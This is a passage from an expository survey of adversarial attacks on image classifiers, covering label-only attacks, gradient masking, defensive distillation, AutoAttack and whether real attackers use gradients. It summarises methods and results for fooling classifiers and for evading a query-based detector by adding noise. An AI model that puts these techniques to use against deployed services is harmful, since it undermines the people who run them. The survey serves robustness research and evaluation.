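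DPAttack also changes the search. Cutting the picture into halves and quarters would split up these patches, so it treats each run of equal signs as a unit and reverses whole runs. This reduces about 150,000 separate signs to between 6,000 and 20,000 runs, depending on the block size. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an L∞ budget of 0.05:

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
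|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 200 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little. The large advantage at 50 queries is convincing, but it nearly disappears by 1,000.

In the last row, DPAttack's successful attacks took 180 queries on average, with a median of 39. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, averaged 74 queries on a ResNet-50 with the same budget. The comparison is rough because the images differ, but Dashtbani and colleagues' remark that label-only attacks need thousands of queries is no longer true for untargeted attacks under L∞. Hiding scores protects a service much less than that remark implies.

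Adversarial training is a better defense. With 1,000 queries against a robust ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of the pictures and RayS on 44.5%. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 21.0% and 20.5%, so DPAttack's better starting point made almost no difference.

Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial image-labelling services. With a budget of 0.05, DPAttack changed the label Google's service gave to every test picture, with a median of 21 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53% of them. Labelling services have many overlapping labels, so some of these changes may be less serious than mistaking one object for another.

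A defender can also detect the attack from its queries, because a label-only attacker sends many nearly identical pictures. Blacklight, a detector, fingerprints recent queries and raises an alarm when too many match. It caught HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA on every picture within 100 queries, and DPAttack on 76.5% of pictures. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to each of DPAttack's queries, Blacklight never detected it, and the attack's success rate rose from 24.5% to 43%. They report results with noise only for DPAttack, their own attack, so this is stronger evidence of a weakness in Blacklight than of an advantage over the other attacks.

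### How much the sign-search proofs guarantee

Liu and colleagues describe their theorems as the first to show that searches like RayS can match the fast gradient sign method. By the formula in one theorem, an attacker would have to draw about 1.5 × 10¹³ random sign patterns for a 50% chance that at least one has a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient of a CIFAR-10 picture. (The paper prints this number as 1.5¹³, which is less than 200.) RayS doesn't draw patterns at random, so this result gives little information about its performance.

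A second theorem does concern the search by halves and quarters. If every round picks the best block, the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones is at least

(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) / G

where the gᵢ are the entries of the input gradient and G is an upper limit on their size. For the four-pixel classifier this is 8/4 = 2, which guarantees three correct signs out of four. The guarantee is weak when a few pixels have much larger gradients than the rest, and every poor choice of block weakens it further.

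### Momentum and surrogate gradients

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) adds momentum to Sign-OPT for L2 attacks. Its method, ARS-OPT, keeps a running record of earlier changes to the direction. At each step, it mixes this record with the current direction, estimates the slope of the distance at the mixture, and updates both the record and the direction.

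A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses a surrogate. The attacker first bisects along the current direction to find the surrogate's boundary, which requires no queries to the target. At that point, the attacker uses backpropagation to find how to turn the direction so that the surrogate's boundary comes closer. The attacker then measures on the target how much this turn helps and weights it accordingly, so a misleading surrogate wastes some queries but doesn't determine the step.

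The earlier surrogate, with weights (3, −1, −0.5, −1), has the wrong third sign for the target. From the starting direction (−0.71, 0, 0.71, 0), its gradient gives a change proportional to (−1.25, 1, −1.25, 1). The target's own gradient would give (−2.5, 2, −2.5, 1), which has the same signs. One step in the surrogate's direction can reduce the target's distance from 0.377 to 0.179, and the attacker needs queries only to measure the result.

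Xu and colleagues compared these attacks with 13 others on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The figures below are average L2 distances on Inception-v4, for which they count anything below about 16.4 as a success:

| Attack | Any error, 2,000 queries | Any error, 10,000 queries | Chosen label, 2,000 queries | Chosen label, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 79.00 | 19.52 |
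| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 65.53 | 12.69 |
| QEBA (HopSkipJump with fewer dimensions) | 16.54 | 3.66 | 58.31 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT with fewer dimensions | 25.02 | 3.92 | 59.15 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT with two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 43.91 | 12.32 |

Momentum alone did not help the untargeted attack here, since ARS-OPT finished slightly behind Sign-OPT. It did help against a vision transformer, where the distance after 10,000 queries was 7.21 instead of 9.90. Searching in fewer dimensions made a bigger difference on Inception-v4. The reduced version of ARS-OPT draws its random nudges from a grid of 9,408 values, compared with 268,203 in the full image.

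The surrogates help most early on, reducing the distance after 2,000 queries from 46.60 to 9.91. But for targeted attacks with 20,000 queries, the reduced search without a surrogate reached a smaller distance, 7.38 compared with 12.32. The choice of surrogate also matters. Against the transformer, a ResNet-50 surrogate reduced the distance after 2,000 queries from 41.91 to 29.26, and adding a partly transformer-like surrogate reduced it to 12.73.

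Xu and colleagues also prove that an idealised PARS-OPT converges faster than Sign-OPT. After T steps, its remaining excess distance shrinks like 1/T², compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that the distance is a smooth and convex function of the direction, but a function that depends only on direction can't be convex unless it is constant. Suppose one direction has a distance of 0.4 and another has 0.2. If the function were convex, a mixture of 1% of the first and 99% of the second would have a distance of at most 0.202. But multiplying the first by a million doesn't change its distance, and the mixture then points almost exactly along it, where the distance is about 0.4. The theorem may explain why momentum is worth trying, but the evidence that the attack works well comes from the experiments.

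### Why targeted attacks cost more

The nearest picture with a chosen label is usually further away than the nearest picture with any wrong label. Using Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on digits, Cheng and colleagues found average L2 distances of 1.42 for a chosen label and 0.99 for any wrong label. No label-only search can avoid this extra distance.

Targeted attacks also need a different starting point, because random noise will hardly ever receive the chosen label when there are a thousand classes. They usually start from a real picture of the target class and move it towards the original. In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, the attack turns a photograph of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat while the predicted label stays "Dalmatian". After about 10,000 queries, people can see only the cat. The early pictures are very far from the original, which explains the large targeted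 distances at 2,000 queries in Xu and colleagues' results.

Attacks that search over signs may also miss the target class altogether. The straight line from the original image to a picture of a Dalmatian is certain to reach an image that the model labels "Dalmatian", but replacing each pixel's change with its sign gives a different line. Yuan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by checking 200 distances along each line. Sign directions based on a picture of the target class reached it 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for those based on a picture of another class.

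Their September 2026 attack, GuidedRay, therefore tries many versions of the target-class picture. It makes each version by randomly adding noise, rotating, cropping or recolouring. It then uses the signs of the version's differences from the original as a direction, which it tests with one query. If the model gives the chosen label, the attack refines that direction with RayS. If the grey picture is the original and (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) is the unaltered reference, the signs are (−, +, +, +), with zeros counted as plus. The test point is at the same L2 distance from the original as the reference, 0.707, and the model labels it B. RayS then starts from an L∞ distance of 0.133.

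The results below use one target-class picture per attack, with budgets of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for ImageNet. RayS doesn't use the picture:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.9% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
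| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

Bounce, published in 2024, is another attack that follows the boundary. GuidedRay did best at every number of queries that Yuan and colleagues report, but its 40.2% success rate on ImageNet required a visible perturbation. In the untargeted test, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of the pictures with the perturbation limited to less than a sixth of that size.

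Most of GuidedRay's failures on ImageNet happen before RayS begins. In a separate test with 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a usable starting direction for only 42.0% of the pictures, slightly above its final success rate. Using 30 target-class pictures instead of one raised the success rate within 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

Yuan and colleagues report that 47.2% of directions from unaltered ImageNet references pass the one-query test, which is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% that reached the target at any of 200 distances. Clipping may explain some of the difference. The 200-distance check clipped pixel values to the valid range, but the description of the one-query test doesn't mention clipping.

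Targeted label-only attacks still fail almost every time against robust CIFAR-10 networks. With the same budget of 0.03 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of the images, and no other attack exceeded 1.3%.

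## What access to gradients is worth

For a colour photograph with 268,203 pixel values, one backward pass gives an attacker a derivative for each one and takes little more computation than a forward pass. A query that returns scores gives one useful number, the loss at that point, and a query that returns a label often gives only a yes or no. Gradients should therefore save a huge number of evaluations. It is less clear whether they also let an attacker find errors that someone without them would miss even after many queries.

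### The same models under different attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran both kinds of attack on the same networks with the same budgets. Their gradient-based attack was Auto-PGD, in two versions. One climbs the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps. The other makes nine runs of 100 steps, each towards a different wrong class. The score-based attack was Square Attack with up to 5,000 queries. These are the accuracies that remained:

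| Attack | Passes per picture, at most | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Digits, L∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.1% | 90.8% | 63.4% | 98.5% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 forward, 100 backward | 44.8% | 69.6% | 31.0% | 90.6% |
| Auto-PGD, nine targets | 900 forward, 900 backward | 44.3% | 69.2% | 27.7% | 90.6% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 forward | 53.1% | 80.9% | 46.8% | 88.6% |

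All four networks had adversarial training. On the first, an attack with 100 gradients removed 42 points of accuracy, while an attack without gradients removed 34 using 25 times as many passes. Under L2 and on ImageNet, Square Attack found about half as many errors as the version of Auto-PGD that takes less compute. On digits, it found more errors than either version of Auto-PGD, which shouldn't happen if the gradients are useful, since an attacker who has them also has the scores.

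More queries can close much of the gap. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, allowed score-based attacks 20,000 queries per picture, on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. One of their attacks, NATTACK, doesn't estimate a gradient. It learns a normal distribution around the picture from which a random sample is likely to fool the model. The accuracies below are for an ordinary network, two kinds of adversarial training (with PGD, and a variant called TRADES) and a defence that averages its predictions over random noise:

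| Attack | Ordinary | PGD training | TRADES | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 87.3% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| One signed step | 21.6% | 56.0% | 60.9% | 29.0% |
| Repeated signed steps | 0.0% | 48.3% | 56.8% | 23.5% |
| Repeated signed steps on a surrogate | 70.3% | 70.2% | 72.2% | 60.0% |
| NES | 0.0% | 65.5% | 66.7% | 79.7% |
| NATTACK | 0.0% | 48.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |

Against the ordinary network, gradients save queries but don't change the result. Against the two adversarially trained networks, the choice of black-box attack matters more than the lack of gradients. NATTACK comes within a point of repeated signed steps, while NES, with the same number of queries, is 10 to 17 points behind. But the signed-step attack was only moderately strong. Both studies tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 44.8%.

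The surrogate attack did worst against three of the four networks. Dong and colleagues generated its examples on a TRADES network, or on the PGD-trained network when TRADES was the target, because examples from weaker models rarely fool these two. Examples from a robust surrogate may transfer poorly to ordinary networks.

Gradients help an attacker most when the model's outputs are noisy. An attacker with full access can average the gradient over many random draws, but in black-box attacks the noise hides the small differences between queries. Croce and Hein saw the same pattern in other randomised defences. One defence kept 48.8% accuracy against Auto-PGD with averaged gradients and 78.6% against Square Attack, even though Square Attack averaged 20 forward passes before accepting each change.

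Direct comparisons that include label-only attacks are rarer. Dong and colleagues included them only under L2. *ARBiBench* (2023), a benchmark for networks whose weights take only two values, ran all three kinds of attack on the same CIFAR-10 models under L∞ and found that label-only attacks needed larger perturbations. In Cheng and colleagues' L2 results on ResNet-50, Boundary Attack's perturbations were still about twice as large as those of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which gives a rough idea of the gap. These label-only attacks predate the sign searches of 2024 to 2026, so the comparisons probably overstate what an attacker loses by seeing only labels.

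### A gradient of exactly zero

Using gradients is sometimes worse than not having them, because they can make a vulnerable model look safe. This happens with gradient masking, when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't help an attacker find them.

Multiplying the four-pixel classifier's weights and b by 25 was enough to make the computed input gradient exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Multiplying the logit by 1,000 does the same even in 64-bit arithmetic. For the grey picture, the logit becomes 800, and the probability of class A falls short of 1 by e^−800, or about 4 × 10^−348, which is too small for the computer to store.

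The fast gradient sign method then returns the grey picture unchanged at any ε, and PGD started from the original picture doesn't move either. A random start rarely helps, because with ε = 0.15 the probability of A still rounds to 1 at about 98% of the possible starting points.

An attacker who sees only labels is unaffected, because 1,000z has the same sign as z and the classifier gives every picture the same label as before. RayS sends the same queries, gets the same answers and finds the same perturbation at ε = 0.1. A signed step computed on a surrogate also works as well as before. Score-based attacks work less well if the service returns probabilities, since these are now 1 and 0 for nearly every picture and small changes to the picture don't alter them.

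An attacker who has the weights can undo the masking with one line of code, by dividing the logit by 1,000 or by differentiating the logit instead of the loss.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and other researchers proposed the best-known defence of this kind, defensive distillation. The defender trains a network that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. Its probabilities then serve as labels for training a second network of the same design at the same temperature. After training, the defender runs the second network without the division. The reported success rate of attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

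Carlini and Wagner worked out why. During training, the second network has to give confident answers even though its logits are divided by T, so it learns logits about T times larger. With T = 100, the absolute values of a picture's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The logits stay this large when the defender removes the division, which leaves the network in the same state as the four-pixel classifier with its multiplied logit. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient of the loss is zero for most pictures, so L-BFGS, the method that Szegedy and colleagues used, finds no slope and stops.

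Carlini and Wagner's own attack takes its gradients from the logits, before softmax can flatten them, and it succeeded on 100% of the pictures. The average distances for a randomly chosen target class show how little protection was left:

| Norm | Digits, ordinary | Digits, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
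| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances nearly doubled, but a distance of 0.023 is still only about six brightness levels out of 255. A second experiment is stronger evidence against the defence. In the original tests on digits, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had cut the attack success rate from 91% to 0.5%. When Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature over the same range, it had no effect on the distance their L2 attack needed (the correlation was −0.05). Raising the temperature made the older attacks fail more often without moving the adversarial examples farther from the original images.

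An earlier L0 attack failed on distilled networks even when it used the logits, because it gave a change in the score of a very unlikely class as much weight as a change in the score of a leading one. Dividing the logits by T should have restored the gradient for the fast gradient sign method, but the method still failed on the distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why. They also broke the defence without using its gradients, by computing high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them to the distilled one.

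### Seven of nine defences

Distillation turned out to be typical. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine were presented as resistant to attackers with full access, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the perturbation limits that the defences' inventors had chosen.

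They describe three ways of losing the gradient, each with its own remedy:

| Problem | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no usable derivative, such as rounding the pixels | Replace that step with a smooth approximation in the backward pass only |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the input or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
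| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long optimisation loop that cleans the input | Search over a new variable that already produces clean inputs, so that the loop can be skipped |

The first remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the four-pixel classifier sees it. A tiny change to the grey picture now has no effect, so the true gradient is zero. But rounding barely alters a picture, so the attacker can ignore it in the backward pass. This gives the familiar gradient, (−1.24, 0.62, −0.31, 0.31). A signed step of 0.16 produces (0.34, 0.66, 0.34, 0.66), which the defence rounds to (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7). The score is then −0.8, and the classifier outputs B. The rounding helps the attacker here, because the score would have been −0.48 without it.

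The six completely broken defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when measured without any adversarial training their inventors had added. Of the nine defences, the two that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients. The four-pixel classifier with its multiplied logit shows four of them, if the gradient attacks start from the original picture:

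| Warning sign | Does the four-pixel classifier show it? |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | No, both fail |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | Yes, a label-only attack succeeds at ε = 0.1 |
| Attacks with no limit on ε don't always succeed | Yes, the picture never changes |
| Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss | Yes, about 1.6% of random points within ε = 0.15 are errors |
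| Raising ε doesn't raise the success rate | Yes, it stays at zero |

All five signs follow from the same reasoning. An attacker with more information, more steps or a larger budget can always ignore the extra, so an attack that does worse with it is broken. Square Attack's better results on digits are a mild case of the second sign.

The absence of these signs proves much less. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list may not cover every case, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. They object because defences that inject noise into the network can pass every check on the list even when their apparent robustness comes from masking.

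Croce and Hein's results include an example without noise, a defence called sensible adversarial learning. It kept 56.6% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 61.3% against Square Attack. The black-box attack did worse, as expected, so a researcher checking for the second sign would have found nothing wrong. But Auto-PGD with a different loss reduced the accuracy to 35.9%.

### AutoAttack

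Each of the attacks that broke these defences needed someone to study the defence first. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on every picture:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a minimum-distance attack that, like DeepFool, heads for the linearised decision boundary
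- Square Attack, which uses no gradients

A picture counts as an error if any of the four succeeds.

The new loss is designed to withstand the kind of masking that defensive distillation causes. It is called the difference of logits ratio, and its untargeted form is

−(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. For logits of (2, 1, 0) with the first class correct, it equals −1/2. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives −1,000/2,000, which is the same. Cross-entropy for the multiplied logits has a gradient of zero. Carlini and Wagner's objective would avoid that problem, but it grows a thousandfold along with the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

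One published CIFAR-10 model showed the effect outside a toy example. Its logits were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and ordinary PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which can't change a single label, was enough to make PGD work far better. This model is the first row below, where each figure is the accuracy left by one attack:

| Defence (CIFAR-10, L∞ of about 8/255) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
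|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

Every attack except Auto-PGD with the new loss fails badly on at least one of these models. The second row gives the best reason to include an attack that doesn't use gradients. The model there is a k-winners-take-all network, in which each layer passes on only its k most active units, so the output jumps whenever that set changes. FAB found no errors beyond those the model already made. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the model with half the accuracy that the cross-entropy attack did. In the third row, Square Attack is the weakest by far, so a test using only black-box attacks would have been just as misleading.

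Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 models without random components. They measured lower accuracy than the models' developers had reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a conclusive one.

The leaderboard RobustBench adopted it as its standard. At the end of 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on the board had a robust accuracy of 65.87% with an L∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by up to about 3% of its range. An ordinary network had 0.00%. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* listed three models for the same test, with 71.1%, 70.7% and 66.1%. The first two date from 2023 and the third from 2021, and such a short list may leave out better ones.

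A fixed test encourages defences that pass it without being robust. The leaderboard is meant to exclude defences that only disable gradient attacks. Its accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, covers more than 120 models and invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular defence. Label-only attacks, which need no gradients or scores, are also a useful check. *RayS* (2020) reports that its label-only sign search reduced the accuracy of several supposedly robust models by up to 28 percentage points more than PGD did.

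### Do real attackers compute gradients?

All these tests assume an attacker who uses an algorithm to search for errors. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers of machine-learning systems use much simpler tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

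Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

Label-only attacks look much harder against a system like Facebook's spam detector than against a model that answers every query immediately. The detector has four layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker may not learn what triggered a block or even that a model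 was involved.

In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so an attack that uses fewer queries can take more hours of work. Papers on attacks usually count only the queries. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found only three that gave any cost in money and none that included human effort.

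This is strong evidence that simple tactics work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The phishing pages came from cases in which the detector was uncertain. If an attacker had pushed a page well past the decision boundary, the detector would have confidently classified it as harmless, and the experts would never have seen it. An incident database can also miss the use of gradients, because the victim may never learn how the attacker chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for research on forensic methods that could detect it.

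Later work has repeated the claim more often than it has tested it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the lack of evidence to argue that costly defences against gradient attacks are a poor investment for network intrusion detection systems. It adds that in this field outsiders can't see the model's gradients, the systems aren't built to answer their queries, and network traffic features depend on each other, so an attacker can't change them freely. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, makes the broader complaint that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice those models are parts of larger systems.

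### The case for assuming full access

Carlini and Wagner assume that the attacker knows everything about the network. They call this assumption conservative but also realistic, because an attacker can train a surrogate through queries and transfer the resulting adversarial examples to the target. Their argument supports testing against more than score-based queries, but it doesn't make full access the usual case, since examples from a surrogate often do much less damage than those made with the target's own gradients. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the PGD-trained network kept 70.2% accuracy against surrogate examples and 48.3% against examples made with its own gradients. When anyone can download a model's weights, as with the model in NVIDIA's traffic-light demonstration, the attacker has full access without needing a surrogate.

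The stronger argument for testing with gradients is that it is conservative. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Nobody can test every black-box attack, including those not yet invented, but another method could find any error that a gradient attack finds. A defender who had tested Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network only with Square Attack would have put its accuracy under attack at 53.1%. NATTACK, which also works without gradients but used more queries, reduced it to 48.6%. Auto-PGD, which uses gradients, gave 44.8%, an estimate that neither of the other two attacks would have lowered.

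*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to Apruzzese and colleagues that an attacker who doesn't compute gradients could make random changes and keep the best, which is much the same attack but chooses candidates less efficiently. The paper doesn't test this assumption, but the results on images make it plausible, at least where the attacker can send thousands of queries and see the scores.

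The two sides are partly answering different questions. A test with gradients estimates how many errors exist within a given perturbation budget. Apruzzese and colleagues ask which threats a company should pay to stop, which depends as much on the attacker's costs as on the number of errors. A phisher who can get past a detector with a decades-old trick has no reason to stay within an L∞ budget, and higher robust accuracy wouldn't stop them.

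They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Hiding the scores or limiting queries can provide this kind of defence. Gradient masking generally doesn't, because surrogate and label-only attacks get past it. It is supposed to stop attackers who have the weights, but they can often repair the gradient.
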